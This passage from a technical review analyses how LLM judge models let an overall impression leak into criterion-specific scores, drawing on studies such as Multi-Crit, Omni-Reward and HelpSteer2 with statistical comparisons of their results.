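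| Deleted sentences | Informativeness | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The criterion clearly made a difference for spelling mistakes, which lowered a text's grammaticality score three times as much as its coherence score. It made much less difference for contradicted facts. Reordering or deleting sentences hardly changed GPT-3.5's scores under any criterion, so the model probably either failed to detect the damage or gave it little weight.

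The clearest failure to follow the instruction is that GPT-3.5 gave lower grammaticality scores when facts were contradicted. The definition of grammaticality left little room for misreading, and GPT-3.5 could recognise bad grammar, since its grammaticality scores fell by 3.36 points when words swapped places.

The leakage model gives an estimate of how much the general preference *g* affects the score for each criterion. Damage that leaves a criterion untouched changes only *g*, so the score for that criterion should fall by *k* times as much as the overall score. For grammaticality after a contradicted fact, *k* is 2.78 / 3.09, or 0.90. For informativeness after spelling mistakes, it is 0.61 / 1.70, or 0.36. Coherence gives 0.94 after a contradicted fact but 0.68 after spelling mistakes, so the leakage seems to depend on what is wrong with the text, and a single *k* per criterion is too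 simple. These estimates are rough, partly because a score already near 1 can't fall much further.

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a fifth of the texts. It was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, did worst at both and barely distinguished the criteria.

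Hu and colleagues described criteria to GPT-3.5 in five ways, from the bare term to a definition with an explanation of every score level. Its scores changed little, although the briefer descriptions made its scores for different criteria more alike. It penalised bad grammar and contradictions even when the prompt contained no criterion, which suggests that it graded this way by default. An explicit instruction to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. Hu and colleagues also had the judges list relevant faults before scoring, or check a draft evaluation against the criterion and revise it, but neither method solved the problem.

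These judges are long out of date, and current ones may do much better on the same test, but the results still influence practice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites them as one reason for giving judges one criterion at a time.

### How much does the name of a criterion add?

If a judge relies on the criterion in its prompt, removing it should make the judge's scores agree less with people's scores on that criterion. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 34 criteria from eight datasets, including news summaries, creative stories and step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems.

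They compared four levels of instruction. The lowest used no grading prompt at all, only the model's perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

Murugadoss and colleagues compared four ways of judging a response. The first used perplexity, with low perplexity treated as a sign of quality. A text has low perplexity when the model might well have written it itself. The second was a generic prompt to evaluate the quality of the response. The third named a criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The fourth was a full rubric that defined the criterion and described each score from 1 to 5.

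The table gives the average correlation with human scores.

| Model | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
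| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

Across the six models with results for all three prompts, the average correlation rose from 0.304 with the generic prompt to 0.341 with a named criterion and 0.358 with a full rubric. Going from the named criterion to the full rubric barely helped GPT-4 Turbo and lowered Phi-3's correlation. For Mistral and Prometheus 2, perplexity gave a higher correlation than any of the prompts. Perplexity involves no instruction, so a model can reach this level of agreement without following one.

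The gains were larger where the criteria were less conventional. On TheNextChapter, a set of stories that people rated for qualities such as surprise and coherence, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the rubric. On SummEval, it rose from 0.345 to 0.369 and 0.376, while perplexity alone reached 0.408. On TopicalChat, which has five criteria for conversations, the generic prompt reached 0.421 and the other two 0.426. A generic judgment of quality may already cover most of what people mean by fluency or coherence, but it's a poor guide to whether a story is surprising.

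The wording of the prompts may also have made the effect of naming a criterion look smaller than it is. The prompts included an instruction to base the whole evaluation on the rubric, but ended with an instruction to "evaluate the quality of the response". A judge that took the last line literally would give an overall score.

Nor does a small gain in agreement mean that the scores hardly changed. If one set of scores correlates with human scores at *a* and another at *b*, the correlation between the two sets can lie anywhere between

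ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

GPT-4 Turbo's figures were 0.414 with the generic prompt and 0.468 with the named criterion, so the correlation between its two sets of scores could be anywhere from about −0.61 to nearly 1. The judge might have given almost the same scores both times or very different ones. A researcher would have to correlate the two sets directly to find out.

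### When the overall mark is the better guide

In the essay study by Bannò and colleagues, judges can become less accurate when the prompt is more specific. GPT-4.1's overall marks were a better guide to both complexity and logicality than its specific marks (0.921 compared with 0.810 for logicality). Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 did slightly better on both when the prompt named the criterion. On willingness to communicate, all three models did better with the overall prompt, and Qwen's correlation rose from 0.457 with the specific prompt to 0.754 with the overall one.

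GPT-4.1's figures are almost exactly what they would be if its overall marks measured only overall quality. Those marks correlated at 0.936 with the human overall marks, which correlated at 0.993 with the human marks for complexity, 0.982 for logicality and 0.976 for willingness. Multiplying 0.936 by each of these gives expected correlations of 0.929, 0.919 and 0.914 between GPT-4.1's overall marks and the human marks for each criterion. The observed correlations were 0.927, 0.921 and 0.910. When two qualities are this closely related, a precise measure of one can track the other better than a noisy direct measure can.

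Trained human raters showed the same pattern. A single rater's overall marks matched the reference marks for complexity at 0.763, while the rater's complexity marks matched them at 0.737. For willingness, the figures were 0.750 and 0.696. The raters also agreed with one another most on the overall mark, so their marks for separate aspects were probably noisier. A better result from the overall prompt therefore does not prove that a judge model disobeyed its instructions.

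Bannò and colleagues' stricter comparison, between each aspect's score and the essay's average across aspects, removes this advantage. An aspect counts as a weakness or a strength if its score differs from that average by at least one standard deviation. If a general impression raises every aspect's score by half a point, it also raises the average by half a point, so the differences stay the same. The method therefore removes halo that affects all aspects equally, but not halo that affects some more than others.

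On this test, the judges did about as well as one human rater. Averaged over the ten aspects, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 out of 100 at finding weaknesses, and the rater scored 31.4. At finding strengths, the best model, Llama 3.1, scored 35.6, and the rater scored 34.6. On complexity, GPT-4.1 scored 74 at finding strengths, compared with 42 for the rater. Two raters combined beat all the models on average.

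Some of the margin over random guessing, however, comes from the choice of cut-off rather than skill. Bannò and colleagues reported each marker's result at whichever cut-off worked best on those 140 essays, so even worthless marks had some chance of looking useful. The models and the people both benefited from this, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the comparison with guessing.

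### Helpful answers are usually correct

Good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so scores on different criteria may be closely correlated and still accurate. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each of the 21,362 chatbot answers in *HelpSteer2*, an Nvidia dataset, on five qualities. In these human ratings, helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.943, with coherence at 0.498, with complexity at 0.181 and with verbosity at 0.060.

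On answers like these, a correlation of 0.9 between a judge's helpfulness and correctness scores is normal, but the same correlation between helpfulness and verbosity would indicate a serious problem. The normal level also depends on which models wrote the answers. In the original HelpSteer dataset, which used weaker models, helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.853 and with coherence at 0.635. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly every answer is coherent, helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy.

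Even so, the 0.943 probably isn't all real. Any two annotators agreed with each other at about 0.79 on helpfulness and about 0.79 on correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Treating that agreement as a correlation, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of

(3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92.

If the errors in the two ratings were independent, the ratings couldn't correlate above about 0.92 even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality. The observed correlation is higher, so the errors were probably related. A halo effect would relate them, and so would a missed mistake, because an annotator who doesn't notice that a boiling point is wrong will overrate the answer on both qualities. Either way, a judge that matches the correlation in human ratings hasn't necessarily matched the true correlation between the qualities.

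### Do judges show more halo than people?

*LLM Judges as Raters* tried to compare judges with people directly, and the result depended on how it made the comparison. The author preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. One hypothesis was that judges would show more halo than trained human raters, by more than 0.10.

Correlations between raw scores can't test this, because they include the real relation between the qualities. The study instead measured residual halo. It first fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay and the strictness of the rater. In simplified form:

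log-odds of a score over the next lower one = essay quality − rater severity − trait difficulty − step difficulty

Trait difficulty accounts for high marks being rarer for some traits than for others, and step difficulty accounts for similar differences between levels of the scale. The residual is the rater's actual score minus the predicted score, in standardised units. If a rater who scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its content and organisation higher than predicted, the residuals for those traits are correlated. Residual halo is the average of these correlations across pairs of traits.

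In the preregistered comparison, 12 judge models scored 977 Portuguese essays on five traits and had an average residual halo of 0.264. The human baseline was 0.148, pooled from two sets of English essays. Raters of one set had values between 0.00 and 0.07, and raters of the other had 0.26. The judge models exceeded the baseline by 0.116, just over the required margin, but they and the human raters scored different essays, in different languages and on different traits.

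The author then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one model to everyone's scores for each set. This reversed the result, with the median judge showing less residual halo than either human rater. On the first set, the median judge had a residual halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans. On the second, the median judge had 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

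The human marks were the same in both analyses, but their residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 because the calibration changed, meaning that the model used a different set of scores to estimate how good each essay was. Suppose two human raters both like an essay and give it 8 for every trait. A model fitted only to their marks will estimate that the essay deserves about 8, so their residuals will be close to zero. If the model also includes 11 judges who gave the essay 6 for everything, its estimate will fall towards 6. Both people will then have residuals of almost +2 on every trait, which looks like halo even though their marks are the same as before.

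The second comparison may have been so unfavourable to people because there were 11 judges and only two human raters per essay. The estimate of each essay's quality therefore came mostly from the judges, so a person who consistently disagreed with them would appear to show halo even if the person was right. The study's author considers the question unresolved and calls for a new preregistered comparison on the same essays and traits. The author also acknowledges that the second analysis came only after the first result was known, and that the opposite result might not have prompted it. In both comparisons, the judges scored several traits in one call, which probably raised their halo, since using separate calls roughly halved it in a later test.

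### Using one criterion in place of four

The developers of Apertus 1.5, an open language model from a group of Swiss research institutions, changed how they trained it because scores for different criteria were highly correlated. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built the training data, using Qwen3-235B to score 6,235,908 answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each criterion had its own request and rubric. The judge could reply only with a digit from 1 to 5, and the score was the average of those digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. The scores for the four criteria correlated at between 0.838 and 0.916, so their average was close to a single measure of quality.

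Scoring each criterion in a separate request evidently doesn't guarantee distinct scores, but two features of the data would produce high correlations even if the judge followed its instructions perfectly. One is that the rubrics overlap. The helpfulness rubric gives the lowest score to an answer with significant inaccuracies, however comprehensive it is, and the honesty rubric gives the lowest score to an answer that is confident and entirely wrong. A judge that followed these rubrics would mark down a false answer on helpfulness and honesty as well as on truthfulness.

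The four scores also rise and fall together because the models that wrote the answers range so widely in quality. The weakest of the 24 averaged 1.60 and the strongest 4.69. A very weak model tends to write answers that are unhelpful, untrue and off the point, so they score lower than a strong model's answers on all four.

On another dataset, with 60,829 prompts and answers from 30 models, Xu and colleagues removed the effects of easy prompts and strong models:

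adjusted score = score − prompt's average − model's average + overall average

Suppose an answer gets 4.5 for truthfulness, the answers to that prompt average 4.0, the model that wrote it averages 3.8, and all answers average 3.5. The adjusted score is 4.5 − 4.0 − 3.8 + 3.5 = 0.2, so the answer is slightly more truthful than expected from that model on that prompt. After this adjustment, the correlations between criteria fell from 0.749–0.849 to 0.641–0.748.

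Xu and colleagues concluded that they could safely score one criterion instead of four, and they used only helpfulness in a later stage of training, where the judge scores answers the model has just written. Average accuracy on benchmarks with known preferred answers seems to support this conclusion. On RewardBench 2, accuracy with each of the four criteria was between 75.8% and 76.1%.

The averages hide large differences, however. RM-Bench includes hard comparisons that test whether a judge puts substance before style. Qwen3-235B got 67.9% of them right when asked about helpfulness and 80.4% when asked about truthfulness, so changing the criterion must have changed the outcome in at least 12.5% of cases. On the easy comparisons, the judge did better when asked about helpfulness (88.5%) than about truthfulness (82.2%). On the other dataset, its scores for the two criteria had an adjusted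 correlation of 0.644, which is high enough to make the criteria look interchangeable on ordinary answers.

Xu and colleagues chose helpfulness partly because truthfulness correlated least with the other criteria and so represented them least well. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the average of all four, but the criterion that differs most from the rest also adds the most information. Xu and colleagues also switched to a newer, smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which got 80.9% of the hard comparisons right when asked only about helpfulness.

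## Does the verdict switch when criteria favour different answers?

When two criteria favour different answers, a judge that picks the same answer on both criteria is wrong on one of them. To test for this error on natural answers, rather than deliberately damaged ones, researchers need people to label each pair separately on each criterion.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, did this for judges that read images as well as text. One prompt shows a picture of several vehicles and asks whether there are more green buses than blue school buses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two answers, and both correctly conclude that there are. One is brief. The other first goes through the vehicles in the picture, but wrongly claims that none looks like a school bus. People preferred the long answer on visual grounding (how well an answer refers to what is in the picture) and exploration, and the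 short one on factual accuracy and conciseness.

### The pairs and their labels

Xiong and colleagues started with 3,538 pairs of answers from 11 models. The two answers in a pair came from either different models or the same one. They mostly kept pairs whose answers were similar in length. For reasoning problems, they kept only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong, so that judges would have to compare the reasoning. They also had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge overall quality, and discarded every pair on which all three agreed, which left 707 pairs.

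Nine doctoral students in computer science labelled these pairs one criterion at a time, with three students per pair, and wrote a short reason for each choice. Open-ended prompts, such as requests to describe an image, had up to five criteria: completeness, visual grounding, factual accuracy, creativity and clarity. Reasoning problems kept visual grounding and factual accuracy but replaced the other three with logic, exploration and conciseness. A label was kept only if all three students agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. A last filter favoured pairs whose labels conflicted. After 289 hours of work, the benchmark had 1,425 labels on 425 prompts, about 3.3 per prompt. The labels conflict on 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts and on 109 of the 126 reasoning prompts.

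Discarding the pairs on which three strong judges agreed probably removed many with a clear overall favourite. In the leakage model, a weak general preference overturns fewer criterion verdicts, so leakage may overturn more verdicts on ordinary answers than it does here. But the remaining pairs also differ only subtly on each criterion, so judges are more likely to make mistakes through lack of skill.

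Each judge received one criterion per call, was told to evaluate the answers "strictly and exclusively" by it, and wrote a justification before naming the better answer. Xiong and colleagues didn't ask for overall verdicts, so Multi-Crit compares a judge's verdicts on different criteria with one another.

### Three measures and what a coin would score

The benchmark has three measures besides ordinary accuracy on single labels:

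pluralistic accuracy = prompts with every criterion verdict right / all prompts

trade-off sensitivity = conflict prompts with different verdicts on at least one conflicting pair of criteria / all conflict prompts

conflict matching rate = conflicting pairs of criteria with both verdicts right / all conflicting pairs of criteria

A judge might pick the long bus answer on every criterion except conciseness. Only three of its four verdicts are then right, so the prompt counts as a failure for pluralistic accuracy, but it counts as a success for trade-off sensitivity because the verdicts are not all the same. The human labels favour each answer on two criteria, so there are four conflicting pairs of criteria, and the judge gets both verdicts right in two of them.

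These scores mean little unless we know what a judge could get by chance. If a judge is right on a share *p* of labels and its errors are independent, it gets all *K* criteria right on p^K of prompts. With 3.34 criteria, that is 30% of prompts for a judge with 70% accuracy and about 10% for random guessing between two answers.

A judge that never switches its verdict can still reach a pluralistic accuracy as high as 31% on open-ended prompts (93 of 299) and 13% on reasoning prompts (17 of 126). It fails every conflict prompt, but on the other prompts it gets every criterion right whenever it picks the better answer.

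Trade-off sensitivity has a much higher chance level. If a judge flipped a coin for each of *K* criteria, its verdicts would all match with probability 2 × (1/2)^K, so they would differ on 1 − 2^(1−K) of conflict prompts: 50% with two criteria, 75% with three and 94% with five. Any difference counts, because verdicts that matched across every conflicting pair of criteria would all be identical. The published totals don't give the number of criteria on each conflict prompt, but the 206 open-ended conflict prompts contain 501 conflicting pairs of criteria. The lowest chance level consistent with those totals is about 62%, and the true level is probably closer to 75%.

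A judge that guesses at random scores 25% on the conflict matching rate, because it has to get both verdicts right. A judge that never switches its verdict scores 0% on both conflict measures, so a judge can score below chance.

Verdicts decided by coin flips would be independent across criteria. If a judge scores below the coin on trade-off sensitivity, its verdicts on different criteria match more often than independent verdicts would, so something other than the criterion must be making them agree. A general preference for one answer would have this effect. A preference for the answer in a particular position would too, because Xiong and colleagues used one call per criterion and didn't swap the order of the answers.

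Noise, by contrast, raises trade-off sensitivity. If a judge ignores the criterion but departs from its usual verdict at random in 10% of calls, its verdicts will differ across three criteria on 27% of conflict prompts (1 − (0.9³ + 0.1³)). A trade-off sensitivity of 30% therefore isn't evidence that a judge is following the criteria.

### How the 25 judges did

The table gives results for nine of the 25 judges, with the open-ended score before the slash and the reasoning score after it. All figures are percentages.

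| Judge | Single labels right | All criteria right | Some difference on conflict prompts | Both sides of a conflict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 / 80.9 | 32.8 / 53.2 | 64.6 / 83.5 | 43.1 / 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 / 77.4 | 29.8 / 45.2 | 62.6 / 78.9 | 38.5 / 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 / 69.8 | 31.4 / 41.3 | 66.0 / 84.4 | 44.9 / 55.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 / 69.3 | 31.8 / 36.5 | 64.1 / 83.5 | 42.3 / 52.0 |
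| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1 / 69.8 | 30.4 / 37.3 | 64.1 / 75.2 | 33.7 / 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 / 55.3 | 9.4 / 16.7 | 36.1 / 66.1 | 17.3 / 25.6 |
| R1-Reward | 55.8 / 54.5 | 17.7 / 19.1 | 45.6 / 62.4 | 20.4 / 24.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7 / 53.2 | 18.4 / 16.7 | 39.3 / 49.5 | 18.0 / 16.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2 / 59.5 | 18.1 / 11.9 | 16.5 / 22.0 | 8.4 / 13.2 |
| *Coin* | 50 | about 10 | about 75 | 25 |
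| *Never switches* | – | at most 31 / 13 | 0 | 0 |

Xiong and colleagues' main result is that even the best judge, o4-mini, got every criterion right on only 32.78% of open-ended prompts and 53.17% of reasoning prompts. Given o4-mini's accuracy on single labels, independent errors alone would produce about 30% and 49%. The figures therefore mostly reflect that o4-mini gets 20% to 30% of single labels wrong, and they don't show that it ignores the criteria. The open-ended figure doesn't show that it follows them either, since a judge that never switches its verdict could reach 31%.

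People would probably do much better. The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.718 on open-ended prompts and 0.805 on reasoning. As a rough estimate, if their errors were independent and the two answers won equally often, one annotator would match the consensus on about 92% of labels for open-ended prompts and 95% for reasoning, and on every criterion for about 77% and 84% of prompts, respectively.

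The conflict measures are more informative about switching, and the two kinds of prompt differ on them. If a judge gets each criterion right with probability p and its errors are independent, it will get both sides of a conflict right p² of the time. For o4-mini on reasoning prompts, p² is 65%, and the observed rate is 65.8%. When three criteria split two to one, independent errors would give a trade-off sensitivity of 1 − p(1 − p), or 85%, and the observed figure is 83.5%. So o4-mini's errors on reasoning prompts look like separate mistakes about each criterion, with no sign of a general preference.

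On open-ended prompts, the same calculation predicts 49% for matched conflicts and 79% for trade-off sensitivity. The observed figures are 43.1% and 64.6%, which suggests that o4-mini's verdicts on different criteria do tend to agree with each other there. The evidence isn't conclusive, because o4-mini may be less accurate on conflict prompts than on prompts overall, and the prediction for trade-off sensitivity depends on the number of criteria.

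No judge reached 75% trade-off sensitivity on open-ended prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 66.5%, and 15 of the 25 judges scored below 62%, the lowest score expected from random guessing. Eleven judges also matched fewer than 25% of the open-ended conflicts. Ten of those eleven got more than half of the single labels right, so they did better than chance on individual verdicts but worse than chance on conflicting pairs. Lack of skill alone can't explain this, because a judge that guessed independently on every verdict would still match about a quarter of the conflicts.

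A high conflict matching rate can also come from judging by length. On reasoning prompts, GPT-4o matched 55.2% of conflicts, more than the 49% expected if its errors were independent. Exploration and conciseness conflict especially often in this part of the benchmark, and a judge can get both right by picking the longer answer for exploration and the shorter one for conciseness. GPT-4o was right on 80% of the labels for exploration and 84% for conciseness, but only 55% for factual accuracy. A judge that uses length this way is responding to the criterion in its prompt, since it reverses its verdict when the criterion changes, but it may not be assessing exploration itself.

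Longer reasoning helped the small judges. On open-ended prompts, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason at length got only 6 percentage points more of the labels right than the ordinary version, but it matched twice as many conflicts (37.3%, compared with 18.4%). On reasoning prompts, the share of conflicts matched rose from 19.2% to 51.3%. The two versions were trained separately, so they may differ in more than their reasoning. InternVL3.5-8B can turn its reasoning on and off without any change to its weights, and it improved less, from 25.0% to 32.3% on open-ended prompts and from 28.8% to 39.2% on reasoning prompts. For the larger models in both families, reasoning made little difference on open-ended prompts.

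Xiong and colleagues also ran judges repeatedly and took the majority verdict on each criterion. This raised o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy to 37.1% on open-ended prompts and 57.9% on reasoning, so random variation explains only a small part of its failures. Most other judges did not improve consistently.

### Judges trained on overall preferences

Four of the 25 judges had received extra training as judges or reward models, mostly on labels that record only which answer is better overall. Three of them, R1-Reward, LLaVA-Critic-R1 and UnifiedReward, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the table shows what the training changed. All three judged visual grounding better than the base model did. R1-Reward, for example, scored 60.7% on open-ended prompts and 58.0% on reasoning prompts, compared with the base model's 51.7% and 46.9%. But none of the four trained judges matched as many as 25% of the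 conflicts on either kind of prompt.

UnifiedReward is the extreme case, giving the same verdict on every criterion for 83.5% of open-ended conflict prompts, compared with 63.9% for the model it started from. Its pluralistic accuracy on open-ended prompts nearly doubled, from 9.4% to 18.1%, but this may be because training made its verdicts more uniform rather than because it follows criteria better. A judge that never switched would also reach 18.1% if it picked the better answer on 54 (58%) of the 93 prompts without a conflict. On reasoning prompts, few of which are free of conflict, UnifiedReward's pluralistic accuracy fell from 16.7% to 11.9%.

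Training on overall labels could plausibly cause this, because it rewards a judge for finding the answer people prefer overall and never for reversing its verdict when the criterion changes. A strong position preference could also cause it. But R1-Reward's trade-off sensitivity rose on open-ended prompts and fell on reasoning ones, so training on overall preferences doesn't always make verdicts more uniform.

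### When the criterion goes against the judge's own preference

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) directly measured which answer a judge prefers without a criterion, which Multi-Crit can't show. The benchmark contains 3,725 labelled comparisons of texts, images, videos, audio clips and 3D objects. Annotators wrote the criteria for each prompt in their own words. For a poem about two cats lying on a pair of shoes, one criterion asks whether the first stanza vividly describes the cats' appearance and position. Three annotators labelled each comparison. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the cases because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because annotators' preferences conflicted.

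They first asked each judge for its preference without any criterion and compared it with the human label under the criterion. They counted a case as unchanged if the two matched and as reversed if they conflicted. Then they gave the judge the criterion and measured its accuracy in both groups. This is almost the overall-versus-criterion test, with conflict pairs defined by the judge's own overall preference. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 26.32% lower on the reversed cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.50% lower.

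For comparison, a judge that always repeated its own preference would show a drop of 100 points. Jin and colleagues don't report the group sizes, but their other results limit the possible accuracies. GPT-4o-mini was right on 74.42% of all comparisons without ties. If the drop is in percentage points and applies to those comparisons, and if at most half of them were reversed cases, GPT-4o-mini was right on 48% to 61% of the reversed cases. The same reasoning gives 58% to 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both judges evidently overrode their own preference at least about half the time when the criterion required it.

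The drops don't have to come from leakage either. In the earlier example with 200 pairs, lack of skill alone lowered a judge's score on its conflict pairs by between 10 and 33 points, and both figures from Jin and colleagues fall in that range.

### Criteria that favour the less popular answer

On LMArena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models, voters often choose between two good answers. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 10,794 comparisons on creative and everyday prompts from the site for *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*. Two annotators reviewed 50 of these comparisons and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases.

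For each prompt and its two answers, GPT-4o then wrote one set of criteria that would favour the first answer and another that would favour the second. Typical criteria are in-depth analysis, or concision and readability. A judge could then compare each pair of answers twice, once with each set of criteria. With one set, the correct verdict is the answer the voter chose, and with the other it is the answer the voter rejected.

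The table shows accuracy on topics that Jia and colleagues set aside for testing. The last column is a minimum calculated from the other two. A judge that fails 13.8% of pairs under one set of criteria and 21.4% under the other fails at most 35.2% in total, so it switches correctly on at least 64.8%.

| Judge | Criteria favour the voter's choice | Criteria favour the rejected answer | Right both times, at least |
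|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.3% | 54.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7% | 64.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.1% | 82.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.2% | 79.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 85.0% |

If a judge ignored the criteria, its two accuracies would add up to 100%. When Jia and colleagues left the criteria out, Qwen3-4B agreed with the voter on 59.5% of pairs and disagreed on the other 40.5%, which gives that total. With criteria, its accuracies add up to 164.8%, so the criteria clearly changed many of its verdicts.

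These switching rates are far higher than the conflict matching rates on Multi-Crit, where no judge got above 66%, but Multi-Crit's task is harder. For the switching test, GPT-4o was given both answers when it wrote the criteria, so they describe a difference it had already found. Multi-Crit's judges had to apply general definitions to pairs chosen for their subtle differences, and people, rather than a model, decided which answer was right.

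Every judge in the table did worse when the criteria favoured the rejected answer. The gap shrinks as the Qwen3 models get bigger, from 9.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 5.1 at 32 billion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest gap, at 11.8. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to training that aligns models with human preferences. They think the Qwen3 models have learned what most people prefer, and that this biases their verdicts even when the prompt specifies a different criterion.

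If they are right, the gap understates the bias, because a judge's own preference often differs from the voter's. Let *a* be Qwen3-4B's accuracy when the criteria support its own preference and *b* its accuracy when they don't. If nothing else made one set of criteria harder, then:

0.595a + 0.405b = 0.862

0.405a + 0.595b = 0.786

The solution is *a* = 1.02 and *b* = 0.62. An accuracy of 102% is impossible, so either sampling error has inflated the gap a little or the judge's own preference doesn't explain all of it. Still, a gap of less than 8 points between the two sets of criteria could result from a gap of almost 40 points between criteria that match the judge's own preference and criteria that don't.

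Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o struggled to write good criteria for answers that were simply worse, but one of Jia and colleagues' results counts against this. After they trained Qwen3-4B on other pairs with the same kind of criteria, it chose correctly on 97.0% of the pairs when the criteria favoured the voter's choice and on 97.5% when they favoured the rejected answer. The criteria for rejected answers must therefore contain enough information to identify the answer they favour, although the trained model may have learned GPT-4o's way of writing them.

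The judges were less accurate when the criteria favoured different answers. Jia and colleagues took the sets that favoured the rejected answer and replaced a minority of the criteria with ones that favoured the voter's choice. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 72.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.3% to 63.8%. The answer supported by most of the criteria was treated as correct, which assumes that all the criteria count equally. A judge that gave more weight to one of the new criteria would lose marks even if it had considered them all.

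### Newer judges

The judges in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on conflicting criteria, but asked for a single verdict instead of one per criterion. An answer won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so the judge had to withhold a verdict when each answer was better on some criterion.

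When Pan and colleagues supplied the outcome on each criterion, so that the judges only had to apply the rule, three open-weight models with reasoning switched on broke it in 2 of 9,720 conflict cases. With real answers, the judges had to work out the outcomes themselves. On pairs from MultiPref, a collection of answers with human scores for each criterion, GPT-6.1-sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 cases where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Two open-weight judges did so in 35 of 46 and 25 of 29 such cases.

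The open-weight models could apply the rule almost perfectly, so the problem on real answers probably comes from how judges score the separate criteria. If a judge scores one answer at least as high as the other on every criterion, its scores don't conflict, and it follows the rule by declaring a winner. A halo effect would cause this, but the judge may also have disagreed with the raters about one criterion. The rates are also imprecise, because there were fewer than 50 cases per judge.

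## Does the verdict move when only the criterion is edited?

A failure on a natural conflict pair is hard to interpret because the two criteria can require different skills. A judge that is right about conciseness and wrong about factual accuracy may just be bad at checking facts. A more controlled test keeps the question and both answers fixed and edits only the criterion. For the pasta answers, the first criterion could be "prefer the shorter answer", which favours the curt one. Changing it to "prefer the longer answer" should reverse the verdict, and changing it to "choose the answer with fewer words" should leave the verdict unchanged. All three criteria require the same skill, comparing lengths.

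A judge should pass both parts of the test. The first is criterion sensitivity, which is how often its verdict changes correctly when the criterion's meaning changes. The second is wording stability, which is how often its verdict stays the same when only the wording changes.

### Pairs that only the criterion can decide

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built pairs in which neither answer is better until the prompt specifies what matters. They started with 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good answers, one better under each criterion. They told it to avoid directly opposite criteria, such as concise and detailed. GPT-4 Turbo then checked every proposal against the requirements and rejected the doubtful ones. This left 10,167 pairs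 for training and 1,000 for testing.

One prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is the use of verified nutritional facts and history, and the second is discussion of the economic effect on the food industry. One answer mentions vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s, and the other discusses sales and supply chains.

A judge that ignores the criterion should get about half of these samples right, and without a criterion every model scored between 49% and 52%. With the criterion, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1%, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B 92.5% and Prometheus 2 79.9%. People agreed with the intended winner on 97 of 100 samples. Pitis and colleagues also rewrote each criterion as a scenario, such as a student preparing a project for a nutrition class, so the judge had to infer what the student would value. GPT-4 Turbo's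 score fell to 74.8%, while people still agreed with the intended winner on 95 of 100.

So these models use the criterion, but the pairs are easy by design. Each answer was written to fit its criterion, so a judge could get the pizza pair right by matching "nutritional" to "vitamin C".

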